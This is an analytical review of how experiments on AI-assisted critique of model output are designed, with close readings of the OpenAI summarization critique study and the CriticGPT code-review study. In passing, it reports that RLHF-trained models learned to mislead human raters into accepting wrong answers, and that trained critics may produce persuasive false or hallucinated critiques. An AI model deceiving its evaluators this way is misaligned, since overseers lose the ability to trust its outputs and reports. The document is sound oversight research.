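# Human control conditions in studies of AI-assisted critique

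## What critique studies ask and which comparisons they need

AI-assisted critique is a method for helping people judge the output of AI systems. A language model produces an answer, such as an article summary or a piece of code. A second model, or sometimes the same one, then writes critiques, which are comments that each claim a specific flaw in the answer. A human reviewer reads the answer alongside the critiques and decides how good the answer is. A critic model is one that developers train or prompt to write critiques, to help reviewers miss fewer flaws.

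Two OpenAI studies set the pattern for testing whether AI-assisted critique works. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared people reviewing summaries with and without model-written critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison for code, using a GPT-4-based critic named CriticGPT, and also scored the critiques CriticGPT wrote without human help.

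In both studies, reviewers who had critiques reported more flaws, but this doesn't show what the critiques contributed. The reviewers may have spent longer on the task, accepted false claims without checking them, or added nothing to what the critic model had already found. Ruling out each possibility requires a different comparison group.

### Why raters need help

Developers of chat assistants rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate samples of a model's output, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts those ratings, then train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. An answer whose errors the raters overlook is therefore rewarded as highly as a correct one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short public account of the summarization study, lists bugs in a codebase and factual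 errors in a long essay as things that people struggle to catch in full. It raises the concern that training will then favour outputs that look good but contain errors that raters fail to notice.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each short Python program, and could write and run their own tests. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs as correct before RLHF and 47.9% after. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The models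 had barely improved at either task.

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average against 540), so carelessness does not explain the change. Those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students fell back on testing, and wrong programs often passed all three to five of the tests that a student wrote. The size of the effect calls for some caution, because the models were small, the time limits were short, and the reward for programming imitated a hurried rater by requiring a program to pass only the two simplest tests in the benchmark. But even with the programs written before RLHF, competent people who were paid a bonus for correct judgements and could run the code accepted almost three in ten wrong programs.

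### Why checking a flaw should be easier than finding one

In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a passage describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and only its closing words reveal that he is Steve from the video game *Minecraft*. A model asked to summarize the setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. Without the critique, a reviewer has to read to the end and notice the omission, but with it, the reviewer only has to look for the game's name in the passage.

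The researchers expect the same to hold for code, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. They also draw an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computation they demand. A rater is like a checker with limited computing power, and a model is like a searcher with no such limit. When raters judge answers directly, they can supervise problems whose solutions are hard to find and easy to verify (the class NP). Critiques extend the reach by one step. Write V(Q, A, C) = 1 if the rater accepts critique C of answer A to question Q. A good answer is then one that survives every critique:

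there exists an A such that, for all C, V(Q, A, C) = 0.

Problems of this form are one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Because the critic model searches for C instead of the rater, the rater could in principle supervise answers they could not judge alone.

The analogy assumes that the critic finds an effective critique whenever one exists and that the rater's verdict V is always right. Neither assumption is safe for real models and raters, and Saunders and colleagues list several ways the scheme can fail. Some critiques are as hard to judge as the answer. For example, a claim about climate policy may depend on an economic question, which may itself depend on a climate forecast. A model may detect that an answer is poor but be unable to describe the flaw. The most awkward problem is that a rater may be unable to tell a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique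 of a poor one.

A critique can be valid, meaning it identifies a real flaw; hallucinated, meaning the flaw doesn't exist; or a nitpick, meaning the claim is true but too minor to matter. McAleese and colleagues add that their contractors could struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims, which suggests that hallucinated critiques are most dangerous where reviewers know least. Experiments have to test whether checking a critique is easier than finding a flaw for a given task and group of reviewers.

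### The arms of an experiment and what each rules out

An arm is one of the conditions that an experiment compares. In the assisted arm, also called the human-plus-model team, reviewers do the task with model critiques in front of them. This arm's score alone doesn't show how much the critiques helped. If assisted reviewers catch 60% of the flaws, that 60% includes obvious flaws they would have caught without the critiques.

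The unassisted arm shows how well comparable reviewers do the same task on the same answers without critiques. It has to run at the same time as the assisted arm, because reviewers improve with practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people recruited online check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. In the initial wave, individual raters working without help were right 75.1% of the time. In a later wave, raters from the same pool, who had more practice, were right 82.7% of the time, still without help. Comparing late assisted raters with early unassisted ones would therefore count this gain of more than seven points as an effect of the assistant. To avoid this, the researchers ran a new unassisted arm alongside their tests of nine forms of assistance. A follow-up experiment had no unassisted arm, so they compared its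 assisted raters with the unassisted raters from the initial wave. In both conditions, people rated only the sentences on which an AI was unsure, and the AI rated the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3% with assistance and 89.3% without, but some of that gain may come from practice.

An unassisted arm can still be a weak comparison if its reviewers spend less effort than the assisted ones. Reading critiques takes time and sends reviewers back to the answer, where they might find flaws whatever the critiques contained. A time-matched control addresses this by giving the unassisted arm the same review time, or the same amount of paid human effort, as the assisted arm. One way to spend the extra effort is to hire more unassisted reviewers and pool their judgements. Jain and colleagues took the majority vote of about five and a half unassisted ratings per sentence, and accuracy rose from 75.1% to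 80.6% with no AI involved. If a critique study spends more human labour on its assisted arm, a gain in that arm may come from the extra labour.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who include a human baseline to report at least how much time the participants had and what resources they could use. It asks for this because a badly run baseline comes out artificially low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a critique study, the same problem makes the critiques look more useful than they are.

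The model-alone arm scores the critic's output with no human filtering it, which shows whether the human adds anything. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), well-designed assistance should let the team beat both the human and the AI working separately. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7% of the sentences by itself, so an assistant that raised a typical rater's accuracy from 75% to 82% would have helped that rater a good deal but still left the ratings less accurate than the AI's own. A developer might still want a human in the loop. Jain and colleagues argue, for example, that a human and an AI together may be harder to fool than either one, because an output tuned to exploit the weaknesses of one still has to get past the other. A study that measures only accuracy cannot support that claim about robustness.

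Scoring a critic alone can require a rule for when its critiques count as rejections. Saunders and colleagues forced their model to critique even perfect answers, so counting every critique as a rejection would reject every answer. They also had the model estimate the probability that an answer contains a flaw, and experimenters could reject answers above a chosen probability. The cut-off they choose partly determines how well the model-alone arm appears to perform.

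The remaining arm shows reviewers critiques that the experimenters know to be wrong, such as detailed objections to a sound answer. (Putting errors into the answers themselves serves a different purpose.) This arm tests whether false claims persuade reviewers. If reviewers accept false critiques about as readily as valid ones, then they mostly agreed to the flaws they reported with assistance rather than finding them. The Google DeepMind report describes this risk as reviewers being "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation until they always defer and no longer contribute anything.

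Many studies have no such arm and split their results by whether the assistant was right. This split is useful only when compared with an unassisted arm split the same way, because an assistant's errors are not random. Among the 280 sentences where the AI in Jain and colleagues' study was least confident, those it got wrong were also harder for people. Unassisted raters were right 61.5% of the time on those sentences and 71.3% of the time on the ones the AI got right.

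### What to count

Three measures recur in this research:

- Recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewers find.
- Precision is the share of claimed flaws that are real.
- Verdict accuracy is how often the reviewer's final judgement of the answer is right, however many flaws the reviewer listed on the way.

Measuring recall requires knowing what the real flaws are. For an ordinary model answer nobody knows them all, and the ones people have already noticed are the easy ones. In an experiment on comparing answers, Saunders and colleagues treated the pooled opinion of five unassisted reviewers as the truth, but they gave up the set-up because it needed so much labelling to show any effect. The usual solution is the planted flaw, an error that someone puts into an answer on purpose and records, so that the experimenters can check whether each reviewer found it. Both OpenAI studies used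 planted flaws. However, McAleese and colleagues list among their main limitations that the bugs people insert differ a good deal from the errors models make naturally.

Recall is also easy to inflate. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. A critic could reach high recall by objecting to nearly every line, but its precision would be low. A count of flaws found is therefore incomplete without a count of the false ones, even when the increase in flaws found is large.

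Verdict accuracy is closer to what RLHF uses, since the reward model learns from the reviewer's rating and not from their list. It has its own limitation, though, because it counts a verdict as correct even when the reviewer rejected a flawed answer based on a hallucinated critique.

### An invented example with 100 answers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that reviewers judge 100 answers, of which 50 contain one flaw each and 50 are sound. Reviewers flag the answers they judge to be flawed, and for simplicity, flagging a flawed answer counts as finding its flaw. In the pooled pair, two unassisted reviewers work separately, and an answer counts as flagged if either of them flags it.

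| Arm (invented data) | Flawed answers flagged (of 50) | Sound answers flagged (of 50) | Recall | Precision | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unassisted reviewer | 20 | 5 | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| One assisted reviewer | 30 | 15 | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| Model alone | 32 | 20 | 64% | 62% | 62% |
| Two unassisted reviewers, pooled | 28 | 9 | 56% | 76% | 69% |

The unassisted reviewer correctly flags 20 flawed answers and correctly passes 45 sound ones, so 65 of his 100 verdicts are right. The assisted reviewer correctly flags 30 flawed answers and correctly passes 35 sound ones, which also makes 65. A paper could truthfully report that assistance increased the number of flaws found by 50%, even though overall accuracy did not change, because the reviewer also wrongly flagged ten more sound answers. The critiques may have made the reviewer more willing to object without making him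 better at telling good answers from bad. Signal detection theory separates these two effects by measuring sensitivity separately from willingness to flag.

The assisted reviewer is more accurate than the model alone, at 65% versus 62%. On net, she removes five of the critic's false flags and loses two of its true ones. The table doesn't show why she flagged 15 sound answers. She may have believed false critiques, or the critiques may have made her suspicious of answers in general. An arm with deliberately wrong critiques would help distinguish these explanations.

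The pooled pair finds two fewer flaws than the assisted reviewer, raises six fewer false alarms, and has the best verdict accuracy in the table. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how long the assisted reviewer takes. If checking the critiques makes her take twice as long as an ordinary review, the pair is her time-matched control, and the money would have been better spent on a second human. If she works as fast as an unassisted reviewer, the pair has used twice her labour, and she should instead be compared with one unassisted reviewer, who scores 65%. The result also depends on the pooling rule. Given the table's totals, both reviewers must have flagged the same 12 flawed answers and one sound one. A rule that required both to flag an answer would therefore have judged 12 flawed and 49 sound answers correctly, for an accuracy of 61%, which is worse than either reviewer alone.

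In a real study, a four-point difference on 100 answers would mean little, because the standard error of a 65% accuracy is nearly five points. Even if these were exact long-run rates, the ranking would hold only for an even split of flawed and sound answers. If only 10 answers in 100 were flawed, and each arm's accuracy on flawed and on sound answers stayed the same, the unassisted reviewer would be right 85% of the time, the pair 79%, the assisted reviewer 69% and the model alone 60%. A reviewer who approved everything without reading would score 90%. With 90 flawed answers in 100 the order reverses, with the model alone at 64%, the assisted reviewer at 61%, the pair at 59% and the unassisted reviewer at 45%. Experimenters who plant a flaw in every answer, or who select answers known to be bad, are working near that second extreme, where a readiness to object raises accuracy.

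A developer cannot tell from these scores alone which arm to prefer, because a missed flaw and a false alarm may not do equal damage in training. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know the right balance between catching bugs and avoiding hallucinated ones. To find it, they would have had to run a separate round of RLHF data collection at each setting of the trade-off, which they judged too expensive.

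## Critiques of summaries: the 2022 OpenAI experiment

Later critique studies build on an experiment that Saunders and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022, which McAleese and colleagues call the closest predecessor of CriticGPT. Some reviewers saw model critiques while looking for flaws in short summaries, and others did not. The researchers then checked some of the results against planted flaws.

### The task and the critic

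The task was topic-based summarization, in which the writer summarizes only what a passage says about a given topic. One question was what an article says about the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Contractors paid hourly by OpenAI wrote the questions and more than 6,000 summaries, aiming for two to ten sentences per summary. The researchers asked for questions that a keyword search could not answer. For most passages, the contractors also wrote one question about a topic the passage never mentions, for which the correct answer is blank.

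The researchers fine-tuned a large language model to produce summaries like ones that contractors had written. Contractors then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, each pointing out one specific problem, and the model learned to write critiques by imitating about 15,000 of these. Finally, contractors read the model's critiques and marked each one as helpful or not. The model learned from about 42,000 of these judgements to give any critique a helpfulness score, which is its estimate of the probability that a contractor would call the critique valid and helpful.

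A single model learned all these tasks together, so the critic was no more capable than the model whose summaries it criticized. Contractors rated its critiques of flawed answers helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, but much less often than critiques by other people. Any benefit to reviewers therefore had to come from the critic finding things that a particular reviewer had missed.

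### Six conditions for each question

The researchers collected three summaries for each question. Their best model wrote one, and a contractor wrote an honest one and then a deliberately misleading one, with a flaw that readers would take a long time to detect. Reviewers examined each kind of summary with and without assistance. Six reviewers worked on each question, one per condition, and none had seen the passage before. The unassisted reviewers therefore faced the same questions as the assisted ones, and nobody could carry over what they had learned from an earlier review of the same text.

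The passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. The researchers chose passages longer than those the critic had trained on because they expected assistance to matter more at that length. This is reasonable for a proof of concept, but the measured gain applies to texts long enough for people to overlook things.

Reviewers in both arms were told to write as many different critiques as they could think of, and to take enough time to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. They had no time limit. They were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which is in tension with the goal of completeness, since ruling out an omission requires reading the whole text.

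Assisted reviewers saw up to eight critiques from the model. The researchers varied the randomness of the model's output between critiques, removed duplicates, and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, which the reviewers could see. These reviewers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there. Every reviewer marked each critique they submitted as minor, medium, major or critical, and categorized it as coverage (the summary leaves out something relevant), accuracy, coherence or other. They also rated the whole summary from 1 to 7, where 7 was perfect.

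Assisted reviewers may have reported more flaws partly because the interface made reporting easier, not just because they saw more flaws. An unassisted reviewer who notices a trivial omission has to decide whether it is worth typing out, while an assisted reviewer can report it with a click. Reviewers may also have treated the visible scores as recommendations. The experiment had no condition in which reviewers saw the critiques without the scores or had to retype the critiques, so it cannot separate these effects.

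### What the reviewers reported

Assisted reviewers reported about 50% more flaws than unassisted ones in about the same time, and the count rose for all three kinds of summary. On model-written summaries, assisted reviewers found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted reviewers, and gave lower ratings on average (4.9 versus 5.6).

Most of the assisted reviewers' critiques came from the model. They adopted about as many of its critiques as the unassisted reviewers wrote in total, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. If the assisted total was one and a half times the unassisted total, then assisted reviewers wrote only about half as many critiques of their own. The model may have already listed the flaws they would have written down, or they may have searched less once they had its list. The difference matters if the model is ever systematically wrong,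 because a reviewer who has stopped searching will not notice what it leaves out.

Reviewers reported more flaws at every severity level and in every category. The largest increases were in minor flaws and coverage flaws, while accuracy flaws rose modestly. The increase in coverage flaws is hard to interpret because every summary leaves things out. An objection that a summary omits some detail is nearly always true, so the reviewer has to decide whether the omission matters.

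Saunders and colleagues published ten sets of reviews, chosen at random from questions on which every assisted reviewer had adopted at least one critique, so the sets overstate how often reviewers adopted critiques. In one set, the model's summary listed the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury, and the unassisted reviewer gave it 7 out of 7. The assisted reviewer gave it 5, after adopting a critique that the summary failed to mention that the Treasury is the government's finance department and marking this as a medium flaw. The question had asked about responsibilities, so the critique is close to a nitpick, and the model's own helpfulness score for it was only 0.17. In another set, the unassisted reviewer rated an honest human summary of a short story as perfect. The assisted reviewer adopted a critique that pointed out a small but real error, which was that the characters work at a golf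 course, not a court.

The ratings were noisy as well. In a third set, a summary misidentified which parent soldiers took away. An assisted reviewer recorded this as a critical error but still rated the summary 7 out of 7. The drop in average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 is therefore evidence that critiques made reviewers harsher, but not that critiques made them better at telling good summaries from bad.

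### The planted-flaw check

Saunders and colleagues used the misleading summaries to check whether the extra critiques were true. The contractors who wrote these summaries had recorded the flaw they intended, usually just one per summary. They later read the critiques that other reviewers had submitted and judged whether these covered the intended flaw and whether each remaining critique was valid.

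A summary about the government of Azerbaijan shows what the check measures. In the honest version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs was responsible for preventing criminal offences "by the police service and ministry staff". The misleading version replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted reviewer of the misleading version complained of two omissions and did not mention the judges. The assisted reviewer adopted a model-written critique that the ministry is not responsible for preventing offences by judges and ministry staff, identifying the planted error. A reviewer can confirm that critique by looking up one clause, but would have to compare a long list of duties with the passage to find the error unaided.

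Some planted flaws were easy to spot. In two of the ten published sets, the misleading summary was blank, implying that the passage had nothing on the topic. In one of these sets, the unassisted reviewer immediately noted that the information was in the text. Easy flaws like this raise the scores of both arms and leave less room for assistance to show an effect.

The table below gives the paper's reported scores and some arithmetic on them. All the paper's error margins are one standard error, so a range of plus or minus one margin covers the true value only about two times in three. To test a gain, I combine the margins of the two arms by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. By a common rule of thumb, the gain should be at least twice this combined margin.

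| Measure on misleading summaries | Unassisted | Assisted | Gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% | 18 points | 2.5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% | −2 points | no margin given |
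| Invalid critiques per summary (derived) | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | no margin given |

The first two gains pass the test. The calculation treats the arms as independent, but both reviewed the same summaries. A flaw that is hard for one arm to find is probably hard for the other, so the true uncertainty in the gains is likely a little smaller than the table shows.

The paper's list of contributions states that assisted reviewers found the intended flaws 50% more often, but an increase from 27% to 45% is a gain of two thirds. OpenAI's public account gives the two percentages without the ratio. The discrepancy matters little because the ratio, about 1.7, ranges from roughly 1.3 to 2.1 within one standard error either way, so a gain of 50% fits the data about as well as a gain of two thirds.

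Assisted reviewers missed 55% of the planted flaws, even though they had eight critiques to draw on and were told to be exhaustive. The paper does not report how often reviewers passed over a flaw that the critic had raised.

The gain in novel critiques is not statistically significant, as it is smaller than one standard error. Saunders and colleagues do not define "novel", but it presumably means a valid flaw that the author had not intended. On that reading, 0.28 of the 0.34 extra valid critiques per summary overlapped with the flaw the author had intended. Some of these were repeats, since reviewers could write more than one critique about the same flaw. In one published set, a summary claimed that a missing man was hiding in the woods to urinate, when he had died. Both reviewers wrote one critique saying he was not in the woods for that purpose and another saying the summary omitted his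 death. The check is therefore good evidence that critiques helped reviewers find the planted flaw, but weak evidence that they helped with anything else in those summaries.

### More valid critiques and more invalid ones

Saunders and colleagues emphasize that the valid share hardly changed, at 71% with assistance and 73% without. In the report's terms, precision stayed flat while recall of the planted flaws rose. But a flat share of a larger total also means more invalid critiques, which the paper leaves the reader to work out. Dividing the valid critiques per summary by the valid share gives the total number of critiques:

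- unassisted: 0.62 / 0.73 = 0.85 critiques per summary, of which 0.23 were invalid;
- assisted: 0.96 / 0.71 = 1.35 critiques per summary, of which 0.39 were invalid.

Assistance added about 0.34 valid critiques and 0.16 invalid ones per summary, or roughly one invalid critique for every two valid ones. These figures are derived and hold only if the reported share covers the same critiques as the reported counts. Without a margin of error for the share, there is no proper way to test whether the rise in invalid critiques is more than chance, but the rise follows from the researchers' conclusion that the share stayed the same while the total grew.

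The harm done by the extra invalid critiques depends on which summaries they target. All the summaries in this check were deliberately flawed, so a false critique could not lower the rating of a sound one. Reviewers also saw the critic's objections to the honest and model-written summaries, but Saunders and colleagues did not score the validity of those objections. The paper's evidence on precision therefore comes from the condition in which false critiques harm the final rating least.

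The people who wrote the misleading summaries scored the validity of critiques of their own work, and the paper does not state whether they knew which critiques came from the assisted arm. If they did, their expectations about the model could have pushed the scores either way. Style alone would probably not have revealed the arm, because the model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of contractors. In the published sets, people working without help also open their critiques with phrases like "The answer should mention" and "The response misses to mention". In their own later study, McAleese and colleagues kept raters blind to the source of every critique. They also made sure that, in evaluations, nobody rated critiques they had written, because they had found that contractors tended to inflate the ratings of their own critiques. That bias does not apply directly to the 2022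 check, where the writers judged other people's critiques, but they may still have been generous or strict about what counted as finding a flaw they had worked to hide.

Random mistakes by the judges are a further problem, because they pull the shares of critiques judged valid in the two arms towards each other. A real fall in precision with assistance would therefore look smaller than it was. The judges rejected 27% of the critiques that people wrote without a model, which suggests that contractors either often wrote bad critiques or often disagreed about what makes a good one.

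### What the unassisted arm can support

The critic was trained on critiques by the same pool of contractors who then served as reviewers. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as using the model to get their contractors to be more careful. The unassisted arm fairly measures how those contractors do without help, but a gain over it need not mean that the critic can find flaws they cannot. Its critiques may have reminded them of what a colleague would have noticed.

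If one unassisted reviewer finds a planted flaw 27% of the time, a rough calculation gives two reviewers working independently a 1 − 0.73² = 47% chance of finding it between them. Real pairs would do somewhat worse, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult flaws. One reviewer with the critic scored 45%, about as well as two could at best have done without it. That is a useful saving in labour if the critic is cheap to run, but it does not yet extend human judgement to answers that people could not evaluate on their own, which is the purpose of critiques in the complexity-theory argument.

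The assistance experiment had no model-alone arm. Nobody scored how often the critic's eight suggestions, taken together, contained the intended flaw, or how many of them were false. The reviewers may have filtered out many false critiques, or they may have discarded correct ones. OpenAI released the experiment's data, including the critiques each assisted reviewer saw and the intended flaws, so a model-alone arm could still be added by judging all the suggestions against those flaws.

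The paper's closest equivalent to a model-alone test used a different task, which measured how often the model could pick out the honest summary from a pair of honest and misleading ones. In one method, the model directly estimated the probability that each summary contained a flaw. In the other, it wrote several critiques of each summary and judged the summary by the critique with the highest helpfulness score. Generating more critiques improved the second method, but it never matched the first. In a related comparison on model-written summaries, the model was also better at recognizing poor answers than at explaining their flaws, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Reviewers who see only the critiques therefore probably learn less than the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues caution that part of the gap may arise because the model recognizes a contractor's writing style and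 has learned that this contractor's summaries tend to be flawed.

### Limits the researchers concede

The limitation the researchers stress is that the task was easy. A reviewer needs about ten minutes to evaluate a summary and understands the material well, so assistance has little room to help. They warn that positive results on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. On a harder task, critiques might help more, because reviewers would miss more without them, or less, because the critiques would themselves be difficult to check.

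The paper also lists several limitations. Summaries have no robust ground truth, reviewers may have trusted the model's summaries too much, and some of the critiques they reported with assistance were unimportant. When contractors chose the more helpful of two critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two answers. If critiques were much easier to judge than answers, one would expect more agreement about them. This evidence is indirect, since two people can agree that both critiques are valid and still disagree about which is more useful. In the abandoned experiment on comparing answers, the improvement from model critiques was within the noise.

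A former colleague of the OpenAI team, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, considered the planted flaws the cleanest evaluation in the paper. The colleague expected critiques to help about as much with the natural errors in model-written summaries, where the effect is much harder to measure. The colleague called the work a "promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work for alignment in practice. The planted-flaw scores are fairly good evidence that the approach is promising, but a gain of 2.5 standard errors on one task with one pool of reviewers is too little to settle whether it would work in practice.

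The critic was trained to imitate critiques written by contractors. The researchers point out that it was therefore unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics that are better than their reviewers. The critic was also not trained to win reviewers over, apart from the mild selection that came from sorting critiques by predicted helpfulness. A critic trained with RLHF may find flaws that reviewers would never have found, but it may also learn to make false claims sound convincing. The 71% valid share in this experiment cannot be assumed to hold for such a critic.

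## Critiques of code: the CriticGPT experiments

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to review code, mostly Python, that ChatGPT had written for real assistant tasks. They used RLHF to train it to earn high ratings from people. The summarization study did not test this kind of critic.

CriticGPT's scores are a poor guide to what a current critic can do. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's account of a later code reviewer, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe CriticGPT as a design for simpler tasks that "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". By December 2026 GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, working together, caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in a benchmark of real code changes, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). The CriticGPT study is still worth reading for its comparisons,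 which put a human reviewer, a critic and the two together on the same kind of task.

### What a critique contains

In this study, a critique is a whole review, usually made up of several comments, each about a passage the critic has quoted from the code.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user wants a Python function that opens a file only if it lies inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and wrote that a user could get round the check with a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) or a directory with a similar name. The objection is valid, because a path such as /safedir_old/notes.txt begins with the same characters. CriticGPT also criticised the function for opening the file in read mode, because some people might need to write to it, although the user had not asked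 for that. McAleese and colleagues concede that the model overstated the severity of the other issues in this critique. In a second example, a short encryption program, they say that CriticGPT hallucinated at least one of the bugs it reported.

This mixture makes critiques hard to rank. A critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim may be more useful than one that correctly points out two minor problems. The researchers therefore had raters answer several questions about each critique instead of marking it right or wrong.

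### Training the critic on planted bugs

Most of the training data began with a step the researchers call tampering. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. The contractor also had access to a critic model and was asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critic and the research team.

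The filter is less strict than it sounds, because it mostly removes bugs that the critic almost never misses. If a critic finds a bug half the time, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. A bug that the critic finds 90% of the time still has a 27% chance of passing.

Planted bugs help in both training and evaluation because raters can check a critique against a known flaw. They also help in training because many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, so critiques of them teach the critic little. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although the researchers measured this only with automatic scoring by GPT-4.

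The contractor who planted a bug then rated three model-written critiques of the altered code, along with a "gold" critique assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. Following the usual RLHF steps, the researchers fitted a reward model to these ratings of overall quality, then trained the critic against it with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT but received less fine-tuning compute. Using a simple extrapolation, the researchers estimate that without the new data they would have needed about 30 times more pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs.

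Contractors can check only part of each critique against the known bug. They rate the rest, such as a claim that a library is outdated, on their own judgment, so a persuasive false claim may score well, and the reward model is trained on that score too.

The last step is a search over possible critiques, which the researchers call Force Sampling Beam Search. Every comment opens with a marker that begins a quotation, so forcing the model to write the marker makes it choose another passage to criticize. The search proceeds as follows:

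1. The critic writes four alternative beginnings, each starting with a forced quotation.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these two with another forced comment, in four different ways.
4. The search repeats this selection and extension until it has completed four rounds.

The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the three later rounds produces 8, which makes 28 in all. The search then picks the candidate with the highest value of

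reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where λ is a bonus for length that the researchers can set. Suppose that a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.7 (invented numbers). With λ = 0.05 the totals are 1.10 and 0.95, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.2 they are 1.4 and 1.7, so the long one wins. Raising λ gives critiques that cover more ground but contain weaker claims. The researchers used four settings, which gave CriticGPT averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Results for "CriticGPT" use the setting that averages four, unless the researchers state otherwise.

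### Four arms and a blind comparison

The experiment has four main arms:

- **Contractor alone.** Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for ChatGPT training review the code and write a critique. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. They took a median of about fifty minutes per critique.
- **Contractor with CriticGPT.** The same kind of contractor finds the response box already filled with CriticGPT's critique and can keep, edit, delete or add comments. This is the human-plus-model team.
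- **CriticGPT alone.** The researchers score the critic's output as it stands.
- **ChatGPT alone.** Ordinary ChatGPT writes a critique in response to a prompt that the researchers adjusted by hand to suit it.

Each arm produces a written critique, and other contractors grade it. In the summarization study, assisted reviewers also rated the answer itself. A better critique here describes the problems in the code more fully, but nobody in the main comparison had to decide whether the code was acceptable. Two smaller tests, one on contest problems and one on answers that an earlier rater had called flawless, come closer to testing that decision.

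A rater saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who had written them, along with the original description of the known bug. The rater answered these questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- whether it points out the known bug, which the researchers call critique-bug inclusion;
- whether it misses any clear and severe problem, which is their measure of comprehensiveness;
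- whether it contains at least one nitpick;
- whether it contains at least one fake problem, which is their term on the form for a hallucinated bug;
- how concise it is;
- how good it is overall, compared with the other three.

Raters used the scale differently, and they were more consistent within a task than across tasks. The researchers therefore used only the order of the scores. If one critique scores 2 for comprehensiveness and another scores 1, the first wins that pair. A set of four critiques yields six pairs for each question.

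Critiques are scored on whether they contain at least one nitpick or fake problem, which favours short critiques. Suppose every comment, whoever wrote it, has a 15% chance of being false. A critique with two comments then has a 28% chance of containing a fake problem, and one with four comments has a 48% chance. An arm that writes fewer comments will therefore score better even if its comments are no more reliable. These scores are related to precision, but they don't measure the share of claims that are true.

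To put several models on one scale, the researchers converted the pairwise results into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. If critic A has a score of R_A and critic B has a score of R_B, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. The researchers chose the scores that best fitted all the comparisons, and counted a tie as half a win for each side.

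### How often raters preferred each arm

The researchers evaluated critiques on two sets of code with known bugs. The natural set contains errors that ChatGPT had made on its own and that a contractor had already noticed, and the planted set contains errors from the tampering step. The table gives the preference rates and the Elo gap each rate implies under the formula above.

| Comparison | Bugs | Preference rate | 69% interval | Elo gap (derived) |
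|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over contractor alone | Natural | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 91 |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over contractor alone | Natural | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 73 |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 90 |
| Model critiques over contractor alone | Planted | more than 80% | not tabulated | more than 240 |

A preference rate of 50% would mean that raters saw no difference. The 69% intervals, like the error margins in the summarization study, cover about one standard error on each side. Doubling their widths gives rough 95% ranges of 58–67% for CriticGPT against a contractor and 56–65% for the team against a contractor. Both ranges are entirely above 50%, so raters preferred both CriticGPT's critiques and the team's to those of unassisted contractors.

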